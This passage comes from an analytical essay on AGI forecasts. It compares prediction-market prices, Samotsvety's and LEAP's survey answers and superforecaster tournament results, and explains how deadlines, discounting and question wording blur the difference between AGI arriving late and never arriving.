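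The page's wording also leads people to think about timing. Its title uses "when", although Metaculus has worded at least one other AI question "When (if ever)". Users can propose factors that might affect the forecast. In December 2026 these were labelled "Hastens", "Delays" or "Increases Uncertainty", so a permanent ban would have to go under "Delays". Some users don't take the exercise seriously. In October 2025, the factors listed for a later date on the weaker question included an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

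These doubts don't show that the 1.7% was too low. Active Metaculus users follow AI closely, and the superforecasters, who left much more probability after the cut-off, underestimated AI progress in the years after the tournament. But accuracy over a few years is weak evidence about a probability for everything after 2199, and Metaculus has hardly any long-range results. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with forecasts made at least five years before the answer was known. Testing whether events that Metaculus users rate at 1.7% happen 1.7% of the time would take several hundred long-range questions, and question 5121 in its original form could not have been counted until 2199.

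## Markets on whether AGI arrives by a given year

On a prediction market, people back their forecasts by buying shares. If the question is whether AGI will arrive before 2030, a "yes" share pays $1 if it does, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs 44 cents, readers usually take the price as a 44% chance. Some markets list a series of years, and once AGI arrives, the "yes" shares for every later year pay out. The prices then give a cumulative probability for each listed year, as the tournament's questions did, but the list rarely extends more than ten years ahead.

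Manifold's play-money market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a definition from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The market requires more than 95%, so a system that couldn't store any new long-term memories would score at most 90% and fail. Outside customers must also be able to use the system, and Hendrycks's team or a credible third party must announce its score within six months of release.

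| AGI before the start of | 30 October 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% |
| Remainder | 30% | 30% |

The market's creator confirmed that "by" means "before", so the last price covers arrivals up to the end of 2034. The remaining 30% covers AGI arriving in 2035 or later, AGI never arriving, and AGI arriving without anyone scoring it in time.

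Only eleven people had traded in this market, so the prices aren't very reliable. In those six weeks the chance of AGI before 2029 fell by five percentage points, while the prices for 2032 and 2035 didn't move. The more likely explanation is that nobody bothered to update the later years, but traders may have concluded that AGI had slipped by only a year or two.

### Real money on an announcement

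Kalshi, an American exchange, takes bets in dollars. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet, gives the full terms of one Kalshi contract. The contract pays out on "yes" if any company officially announces before 1 January 2031 that it has achieved or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. In June 2026 the prices were 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031, which leaves 27% for no qualifying announcement before 2031.

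The last two prices imply that if no company has made the announcement by the start of 2030, the chance of one that year is 7%. The same calculation for 2029 gives 19%. If that rate had continued for another year, the remaining probability of no announcement would have been about 23%. Traders may believe that a company that hasn't claimed AGI by 2030 probably won't, or the last contract may attract little attention.

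A second Kalshi contract pays only if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI by the end of 2029. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The remaining 56% includes cases in which another company announces AGI and OpenAI doesn't.

Neither contract requires anyone to test the system. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay comparing several such markets, argues that OpenAI might announce AGI to promote its technology, so the market price for an announcement probably overstates the chance that AGI arrives. The price could also understate that chance, since a company might build AGI without calling it that.

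### Why the lists stop so early

A market on whether AGI will arrive needs a deadline, after which it can pay people who bet "no". Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* has no deadline and stays open until most respondents to a yearly poll agree that AGI existed in the previous year. If AGI never comes, the market never closes, and people who correctly bet against every year on the list never collect.

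An organiser could choose a very late deadline instead, but a payment that far away is worth little today. At 4% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth 1/1.04^74 today, or about 5.5 cents. A trader who was certain that AGI would not arrive by then should pay no more than 5.5 cents for "no". If "yes" stood at 90 cents, "no" would cost 10 cents, and this trader would have no reason to buy it and correct the price.

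Exchanges do occasionally list contracts with distant deadlines. *kalshi scraper*, a public dataset of Kalshi's contracts, includes one on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099, which traded at about 11 cents in April 2026. Unlike a contract on AGI, however, this one also ends when Musk dies. He would be 128 in 2099, so "no" will probably pay decades before the deadline.

### How the payment date changes the price

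Even a deadline in 2035 can distort the price, because "yes" pays soon after AGI arrives while "no" pays only at the end. Suppose that in December 2026 everyone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that if it arrives, it arrives in four years. Traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, so today the shares are worth

"yes": 0.70 / 1.04^4 = 59.8 cents

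"no": 0.30 / 1.04^9 = 21.1 cents

A "yes" share and a "no" share are together worth 80.9 cents, but the pair must cost $1 because one of them is certain to pay $1. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, an essay about a similar distortion, identified this rule as the source of the problem. The "yes" price that gives both sides the same expected return is 59.8/80.9 of a dollar, or 74 cents. Someone reading that price as a probability would put the remaining probability at 26%, although every trader believes it is 30%.

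The price needn't settle at 74 cents either. A trader who shares the common belief will pay at most 59.8 cents for "yes" and 21.1 cents for "no". If "yes" trades between 59.8 and 78.9 cents, such traders have no reason to buy either share, so a wrong price can persist.

Differences of opinion cause another distortion, which *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) traces to earlier work by the economist Werner Antweiler. When "yes" costs 70 cents, "no" costs 30. A trader who thinks the "yes" price is three cents too high expects to make 10% on "no", while one who thinks it is three cents too low expects only 4.3% on "yes". If both need a good return to justify a long wait, more of the doubters will trade, and they push the "yes" price down toward 50%. The same effect pushes prices below 50% up. The two distortions therefore work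 against each other in the 70% example, but both raise the price of a long shot.

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found this pull toward 50% in real transactions. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but significantly biased for distant events, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high.

The effect of waiting is easiest to see when nobody seriously doubts the result. On Polymarket, a large exchange that uses cryptocurrency, "no" on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents for months. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) treated the bet as an investment. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) examined Polymarket contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. Such prices tend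 to be further below a dollar when the wait for payment is longer, and adjusting for the cost of waiting removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. Some of what the adjustment removed may be real doubt about the outcome, since a price of 95 cents doesn't show whether the missing 5 cents reflects doubt or waiting.

Traders sometimes demand a return much higher than 4% a year. In June 2024, Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, though the true chance was closer to 1%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* calculates that betting against them offered a fairly safe 16% a year, which traders passed up to keep cash for other election bets. If traders demanded 16% for the whole nine years, the "yes" share in the 2035 example would cost 83 cents. Election-year conditions won't last that long, so this is an extreme case.

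### How much interest helps

An exchange can reduce the distortion by paying interest on the shares people hold. In early December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.50% a year on open positions as well as cash. The rate can change at any time, and only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 receive it.

In the 2035 example, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere is only half a percentage point a year worse off if the exchange pays 3.50%. The balanced price, which treats both sides equally, drops from 74 cents to 70.5, and the range in which nobody wants to trade shrinks from 19 cents to less than three. This nearly solves the problem, but only for people whose alternative is a savings account. Someone who expects 8% a year from shares still gives up more than 4 percentage points a year by betting, and the balanced price for such traders is again 74 cents.

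In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on selected markets covering elections, leaders who might leave office and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not on any AGI market. Manifold's traders can't put their play money in a bank, but they also can't use what they commit until 2035 for other bets, so delay is a drawback there too.

There is little direct evidence on how well paying traders interest works, because Kalshi introduced it only in October 2024. Maresca simulated it using AI language models as traders. Lengthening the wait for a payout from four days to two years increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest also raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62% when the wait was two years, compared with 75% when it was four days.

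An error of 0.72 points is far below the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from Page and Clemen's data on human traders. Language models may behave more rationally than people, and two years is much shorter than nine. The result is good evidence that interest draws people into a market, but weaker evidence that the price of a 2035 contract is accurate.

### What belongs in the remaining 30%

Most of Manifold's remaining 30% is probably for AGI arriving in 2035 or later, rather than never. The market's prices don't separate the two, but the Metaculus community's February 2025 forecast allows a rough estimate. It put 25% of the probability after April 2038 and only 1.7% after 2199. In the same proportions, about two of Manifold's 30 percentage points would be for everything after 2199, including "never".

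The 2022 superforecasters' answers allow a higher probability that AGI never arrives. Interpolating linearly between their answers for 2030 and 2050, about 95% of their probability remained at the end of 2034, and at most 25.2 percentage points of that could be for "never". That is just over a quarter of the remainder, which would be about eight of Manifold's 30 points. These proportions come from different people using different definitions, but in both, late arrival accounts for much more of the remaining probability than "never" does.

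Traders have no more reason than the tournament's forecasters did to work out how the remaining probability splits between "later" and "never", since Mara and Tom would buy the same shares and receive the same payments. If payment dates can move the price by four points, the resulting error could be larger than the whole probability of "never".

### Joining market prices to longer forecasts

Readers often see these prices next to forecasts of another kind. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year, and that Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures don't belong on one curve, because the first covers only an announcement by OpenAI, while the second covers the arrival of AGI from any source.

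Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power "place central estimates in the 2030s", compared with a survey median of 2047, but they warn that definitions differ. The research group Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own summary, which averages many models and forecasts using weights chosen by its staff.

A market's listed years may also not cover its median. Manifold's prices pass 50% in late 2030 if they rise evenly between the listed years. The OpenAI contract stops at 44%, so it has no median unless someone extends it. The contract on any company is already at 64% for its first listed date, so its median falls before 2029.

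Anyone who averages a market with a longer forecast also has to decide what happens to the market's remainder. The calculation below gives equal weight to Manifold's December 2025 prices and the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom, with straight lines between the dates each group was asked about. (The answers are three years older than the prices and use another definition, which is already a poor start.)

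| What happens to Manifold's last 30% | Year the average reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Ignored, with the other 70% scaled up to 100% | 2034 |
| Spread over later years at the rate implied for 2032–2034 | 2043 |
| Counted as "never" | 2059 |

All three rows use the same inputs, but their results span 25 years. Averaging the two medians, late 2030 and 2077, gives 2054. If a dashboard showed any of these as "the AGI date", that date would mostly reflect the designer's assumption about how to divide the probability remaining after the cut-off, which no trader had divided.

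Some markets display an average year instead of a median, which mixes "whether" and "when" in another way. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general AI question runs to 2100, and in April 2026 it showed an "expected" year of 2036.38. If AGI never arriving is counted as 2100, a 90% chance of AGI in 2030 and a 10% chance that it never comes average out at 2037, the same result as complete certainty that AGI will arrive in 2037.

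A dashboard can avoid most of these problems by drawing each forecast separately and ending the market's line at its last listed date. For the end of 2034, it would show 70% from Manifold's traders and about 5% from the superforecasters, with no market figure for later years.

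## Two forecasts that state whether AGI arrives apart from when

A forecaster can state the chance that AGI ever arrives without saying when. Two members of the forecasting group Samotsvety did this in January 2023, in footnotes to a table of dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel of its repeated survey, LEAP, separate questions about whether AGI would arrive and when, but the first question covered only the years before 2100.

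### Samotsvety's eight forecasts

Samotsvety's members met on 21 January 2023 after Epoch AI asked them for new figures. Their definition of AGI included a hard Turing test, which required at least half of the judges to find the system more human than at least a third of its human competitors.

A reader commenting under Samotsvety's forecast objected that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it could transform the economy. If some quirk always let judges identify machines, AGI would count as "never" arriving, even if AI ran the economy. The group had told its members to follow the spirit of the definition, so such cases probably had little effect on the answers.

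Each of the eight members gave probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years in which their probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Samotsvety's headline figures are simple averages: 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The group also averaged the odds, p/(1 − p), by multiplying the members' odds, taking the eighth root and converting the result back to a probability. That gives 82% by 2100, so the choice of method changes the probability left after 2100 by only about a point.

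The footnotes belong to the members listed as F1 and F6, who named no year for 90% and put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%. This range is only those two members' view. The group's average chance of AGI arriving by 2100 is 81%, so its chance of AGI ever arriving can't be as low as 80%. The range therefore doesn't show that 10 to 20 of the group's remaining 19 points are for "never".

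The other six members each named a year for 90%, so none of them can have given "never" more than 10%. That is enough to set limits for every member. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Member | By 2100 | Year of 90% | Remainder | Never | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 78% | none | 22 | 10–20 | 2–12 |
| F3 | 87% | 2120 | 13 | 0–10 | 3–13 |
| F4 | 93% | 2088 | 7 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
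| F5 | 91% | 2075 | 9 | 0–9 | 0–9 |
| F6 | 80% | none | 20 | 10–20 | 0–10 |
| F7 | 80% | 2250 | 20 | 0–10 | 10–20 |
| F8 | 70% | 2200 | 30 | 0–10 | 20–30 |
| F9 | 67% | 2250 | 33 | 0–10 | 23–33 |
| Average | 81% | | 19 | 2.5–12 | 7–17 |

On average, "never" accounts for between 2.5 and 12 of the 19 points, and late arrival accounts for the rest. The range is wide because six members gave only an upper limit for "never". If the members had also been asked for the year by which they thought AGI was 99% likely to arrive, that limit would have fallen from 10 points to 1 for anyone who could name a year.

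F9 gave the lowest probability of AGI by 2100 but was not the group's strongest doubter that it would ever arrive. At least 23 of F9's 33 remaining percentage points are for arrival after 2100. F1's probability for 2100 was 11 points higher, but F1 also gave a higher probability that AGI would never arrive.

F1's probability of AGI rises only from 75% by 2050 to 78% by 2100. In a medical trial, a curve this flat would suggest that most of the patients who were going to relapse had already done so. Even so, the remaining 22% does not all mean "never", because F1 put the probability of "never" at no more than 20%. F1's answers also imply that if AGI has not arrived by 2050, there is a 40% to 80% chance that it never will. For F6, the same calculation gives 29% to 57%.

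Both members gave catastrophe as the reason AGI might never arrive. F1 meant catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and called the estimate very uncertain. F6 excluded disasters caused by misaligned AI, but said that other existential risks grow as people use more advanced AI, for example to command nuclear weapons. On this view, progress toward AGI also raises the chance that a catastrophe will permanently prevent it.

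Some members had another source of doubt, which points toward late arrival. They still gave substantial weight to methods such as Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years of failure, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year, so the chance that another m years also fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

From 1956, when AI research got its name, to the end of 2022, there were 67 years without AGI. Given that record, the rule leaves a 47% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2100, and 23% by the end of 2250. This probability keeps shrinking toward zero at later dates, so a forecaster who relied on the rule alone would have substantial doubt about AGI by 2100 but still treat its eventual arrival as certain.

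### How averages and curves hid the doubters

Samotsvety reported an average of 2164 for the year in which the probability reaches 90%, based on six of the eight forecasters, because F1 and F6 gave no year. The median of those six years is 2160. If F1 and F6 count as later than everyone else, the median of all eight is 2225. Leaving out these two, who thought AGI might well never arrive, therefore makes the median 65 years earlier.

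Fitting curves to the Samotsvety members' forecasts also removed their doubt about whether AGI will arrive. David Atkinson, who was updating Epoch AI's review of forecasts, explained in a comment under Samotsvety's figures that he fitted a gamma distribution to each member's forecast and combined the curves by averaging the odds. This gave an 89% chance of AGI by 2100, compared with 82% when Samotsvety combined the members' own answers in the same way.

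A gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so it cannot represent the view that AGI may never come. One that matched F1's answers for 2030 and 2050 would give about 97% by 2100, but F1 said 78%. Atkinson's curves were also approximate fits to several answers from each person, so this limitation may not explain the whole increase.

### Since January 2023

An earlier Samotsvety forecast gave AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2100, leaving 27% for later or never. By January 2023 that remainder had fallen to 19%. The group attributed the change partly to more time spent thinking about the subject and more experience with the latest AI systems. It didn't say whether the eight-point drop came from the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or the chance that it never does. The two forecasts also defined AGI differently.

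*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, still relied on Samotsvety's 2023 forecast. It noted that Samotsvety's forecasters, unlike the superforecasters, are selected for their interest in AI. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been more eager to take part, and that its record of accuracy comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

The nearest thing to a successor is a spring 2026 forecast from Sentinel, a forecasting group that Samotsvety's co-founder Nuño Sempere helped set up. Sentinel asked about superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and told forecasters to assume no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Five forecasters gave median years of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

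The latest 90th percentile in the group was "never", so at least one person saw a chance of 10% or more that superintelligence would never arrive, even assuming no catastrophes or slowdowns. That leaves reasons such as technical impossibility, which neither F1 nor F6 mentioned.

Another Samotsvety co-founder, Eli Lifland, has also published newer dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They too assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such assumptions suit readers who want to know how fast the technology could move, but they exclude some of the ways AGI might never arrive, so the resulting probabilities are not directly comparable with those of F1 and F6.

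### LEAP's two-part question

LEAP surveys a much larger group. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

In the eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it is that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would expect that agreement if it happens.

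AGI here means a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if they later improve, perhaps with AI's help.

Under these conditions, a future with extremely capable AI could still count as "no AGI". A system would not qualify if it beat professionals in every office job except one, if a company kept it for its own use, or if a government banned its sale. However, the system does not need a robot body, so in that respect the conditions are easier to meet than those of the Metaculus question with the model car.

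A footnote in the institute's article gives a shorter definition of AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the top, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The figures below are based on the longer definition, which the article gives alongside the question.

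The median expert gave an 80% chance of a panel majority before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts for when were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was also 80%, and their 50% year was slightly earlier, at 2047. Both groups therefore left a 20% chance of no panel majority before 2100, whereas their remaining probabilities on the Bostrom question in 2022 had differed by about ten points.

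### From two answers to one curve

To find the probability of AGI by a given date, we multiply the chance that it arrives before 2100 by the chance that it has arrived by that date if so. For the experts this gives:

| Date | Assuming AGI before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore thought AGI had a somewhat less than even chance of arriving by 2050. The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50%, which is when the middle column reaches 62.5%. These values are halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median is about 2057.

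A reader could easily miss these seven years because the heading in the institute's article gives 2050 as the median forecast without making clear that this assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The text below the heading correctly presents 2050 as conditional, but people tend to repeat headings. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, so their unconditional median must also be later than the year in the article.

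The size of the correction depends heavily on the first answer. If the experts had given a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and the same conditional dates, their unconditional median would have been about 2053. With a 70% chance, it would have been about 2063.

Strictly speaking, we can't multiply the medians of separate answers, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100. On the second question, the three answers for arrival by 2050 are 90%, 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The table below matches the same six answers to people in three ways.

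| Second answer of the person who gave 95% | Of the person who gave 80% | Of the person who gave 30% | Their chances of AGI by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 85.5%, 40%, 6% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 47.5%, 72%, 6% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 85.5%, 16%, 15% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians gives the right answer in the first row, where the panellists who are more confident that AGI will arrive also expect it sooner. That pattern seems natural, but the published medians don't show whether it held among LEAP's experts.

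Samotsvety's individual answers provide a small test of the LEAP conversion. Dividing each member's probability for 2050 by their probability for 2100 gives the chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives by 2100. The median of these chances is 80%, and the median probability for 2100 is also 80%. Multiplying the two medians gives 64% for 2050, close to the actual median of 65%. This suggests that the LEAP conversion is probably about right, although the sample is only eight people who had discussed the subject together.

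### What stays in the remaining 20%

The two-part question lets panellists who doubt that AGI will arrive say so in their first answer. The percentile format behind Hadshar's tournament dates did not allow this.

Mara and Tom would still give the same answers, 75% and 2048. If the first question had asked whether AGI will ever arrive, Mara would have answered 100% and 2060, and Tom's answers would not have changed.

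For an expert with the median answer, "never" could be anything from 0% to 20%. The experts' curve is still rising where it ends, which is weak evidence that some of the remainder is for late arrival. Of the 40 percentage points left at the end of 2065, half fall before 2100. At the same rate, half of the remaining 20 would fall in the next 35 years. But the panellists didn't forecast those years, and someone who believes that a long failure to build AGI suggests a permanent obstacle would expect the rate to drop.

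In the same wave, the institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The answers may help explain the dates, but an obstacle that blocks AGI in 2040, such as a shortage of electricity, could be gone by 2060. To learn about the remaining 20%, the institute would have to ask which obstacles might last forever.

The "when" forecast can already be partly tested. Panellists also forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. All three groups' median forecasts for the best result by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes. Results like this can lead a panellist to expect AGI sooner, but they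 are much weaker evidence about whether a catastrophe or a permanent ban will prevent it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the first, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the second. The first wave included questions about global catastrophes, which F1 and F6 cited as reasons for "never". Its answers can't simply be subtracted from the 20%, because a catastrophe counts towards the 20% only if it comes before AGI and permanently prevents it.

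### What panellists will agree on, and what will happen

LEAP's question is about a vote, so the 20% also covers futures in which AGI arrives but most panellists don't accept that it has. The institute had already had trouble with this kind of wording. In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

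The institute's report on the first three waves, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. A blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), explained why that was wrong, crediting another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake. The criticism separates three quantities:

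- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer
- the share of panellists who will choose "rapid"

The survey asked for the share, a footnote in the report described the chance of a panel verdict, and the main text reported the chance of rapid progress itself. The first two differ whenever the panel might be wrong. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

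0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

A share is even less like a probability, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose another forecaster also gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the penalty is based on squared error, as the institute's was, the best answer is the weighted average, 36%. If it is based on absolute error, the best answer is 20%, the share expected if progress isn't rapid, which is the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal suspected that many had given their own probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so.

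The institute corrected the report, and *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the design because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, which would leave no agreed outcome for scoring a direct forecast, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also objected that one question had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as fair.

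But titotal doubted that a single question could separate a panellist's own view from the panel's. A forecaster might answer 50% because she is unsure about AI and trusts the panel to judge it correctly, or because she thinks the panel will vote at random.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the worst of this, since it asks for the probability of a majority and not for a share of votes. It still isn't the probability that AGI arrives. As on the Bostrom question, write A for the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and s for the chance that the judge, here a panel majority, recognises it in time. If f is the chance that a majority announces AGI before 2100 although no such system has arrived, then

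P(yes) = A × s + (1 − A) × f

If P(yes) is 80%, a panellist who trusts the panel completely puts A at 80%. If s is 90% and f is zero, A is 89%, and the chance of no AGI before 2100 is only 11%. If s is 100% but f is 20%, A is 75% and that chance is 25%. A false alarm is a real possibility because a mistaken majority in any one year before 2100 would be enough to cause it.

A vote of experts is still a better test than Bostrom's word in some ways, because it doesn't depend on one person's lifespan and a few panellists with an eccentric standard wouldn't decide the result. But the institute planned to run LEAP's monthly surveys only through 2028, so the panel whose majority is supposed to settle the question may not exist for most of the century. The expected year is also the year when most panellists agree that AGI has arrived, and AGI could arrive earlier if they take a long time to accept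 it.

For the 2025 question, titotal recommended asking panellists directly for their own probabilities, then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. Similarly, for the AGI question, panellists could first give their own probabilities that AGI arrives before 2100 and that it ever arrives. They would then predict the panel's median for each, and the institute could score those predictions as in the tournament's reciprocal scoring.

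## Why superforecasters and experts gave different answers

Much of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in 2022 must have been about when AGI would arrive. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI was a third of the experts' for 2030, 45% of it for 2050 and 88% of it for 2100. If the two groups had agreed on timing and the superforecasters had only thought AGI less likely ever to arrive, that ratio would have been the same at every date. The gap in percentage points would also have grown as both groups' probabilities rose, but it fell from 25 points for 2050 to 10 points for 2100.

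### Before 2050 and after it

The table converts the medians that Hadshar reports into the average chance per year of an affirmation, assuming there was none in earlier years. The last column gives the chance of an affirmation by 2100 if there is none by 2050.

| Group | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | By 2100 if none by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 68% |
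| All experts | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 72% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 76% |

From 2030 on, the experts' yearly chance hardly changes. The superforecasters' starts much lower, doubles after 2050 and ends up close to the experts'. Suppose the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 45.5% for 2050 and kept their own view of the following fifty years. They would have left about 17% after 2100 instead of 25%, so roughly eight of the ten points between the groups come from the years before 2050. (Doing the swap in the other order makes it seven.)

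Answers to the tournament's question about when a system will pass four tests show a similar pattern. Measured from 2022, the superforecasters' 5th-percentile date was nearly twice as far away as the experts', their median date was 1.6 times as far, and their 95th-percentile date was 1.3 times as far.

None of this proves that the groups agreed about "never", which the published medians leave open for both.

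### Old predictions and recent trends

Many forecasters distrusted predictions that AGI would arrive soon because earlier predictions of this kind had failed. Team 340 thought that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and Team 336 gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example of someone whose bold claims about AGI hadn't come true. In Team 341, a few members expected the four-test system within about ten years, based on the models of the last year or two, while others pointed to the many optimistic forecasts made over some 75 years of AI. Team 343 argued that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, not later.

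Some of the evidence for a recent speed-up was weaker than it looked. Team 341 cited surveys in which AI researchers' median wait for human-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter. Because the surveys were six years apart, the expected date had moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059.

A preference for history over trends would explain why superforecasters gave so little probability to the early decades, but not why they gave 74.8% by 2100. Team 341 quoted results from semi-informative priors, a method that relies heavily on how long researchers have tried without success. It gives 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is far higher, and their yearly chance rises over time, whereas a long run of failures should make it fall. They seem to have used the historical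 record to lower their estimates for the next few decades, then largely ignored it for later ones.

It is also hard to tell how much this argument divided the two groups rather than individuals within them. The organisers merged superforecaster and expert groups during the tournament, so a team's rationale doesn't show which group an argument came from.

### Doubts about scaling

In their rationales, some forecasters doubted that more computing power would be enough to produce AGI. Others thought that developers would run short of money, chips or data before they could test this.

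Hadshar provides a way to test how much the second doubt matters. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy built a model, called biological anchors, of when developers could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The tournament asked about several of the model's inputs. Hadshar reports the model's results using the superforecasters' answers for those inputs, while keeping Cotra's estimate of how much computation the training requires.

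| Chance that the computing power is attainable | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| With Cotra's 2020 inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |

The gap for 2050 is 26 points, almost exactly the same as the gap between superforecasters and experts on the Bostrom question. The match must be partly luck, since Cotra is one researcher and affordable computing power is not the same as AGI. Still, the result shows that people who agree completely about what AGI requires can differ by 25 points for 2050 just because they expect different progress in hardware, budgets and algorithms.

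The tournament's experts expected somewhat faster progress than the superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares both groups' forecasts with the figures Epoch AI used in its own model.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

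If we take the middle of each range and ignore hardware prices, the experts' forecasts reach the superforecasters' 2050 level by about 2043, seven years earlier. On the Bostrom question, the experts were about twelve years ahead, since a straight line between their answers for 2030 and 2050 reaches 20.5%, the superforecasters' answer for 2050, in 2038. Slower expected growth in spending and algorithms could therefore account for roughly half of the superforecasters' delay. The two groups were much closer to each other than to Epoch AI.

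The first doubt, that scaling might not be enough, is harder to measure. Team 341 observed that most human behaviour isn't digitised, which leaves many problems without training data. Team 343 warned that a curve heading for a plateau looks exponential at first, when nobody can tell where it will bend. Forecasters who disagreed pointed to Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022 that handled many unrelated tasks. Team 336 thought more computing power and data probably couldn't overcome every bottleneck, but added that AGI could arrive this century even if some remained.

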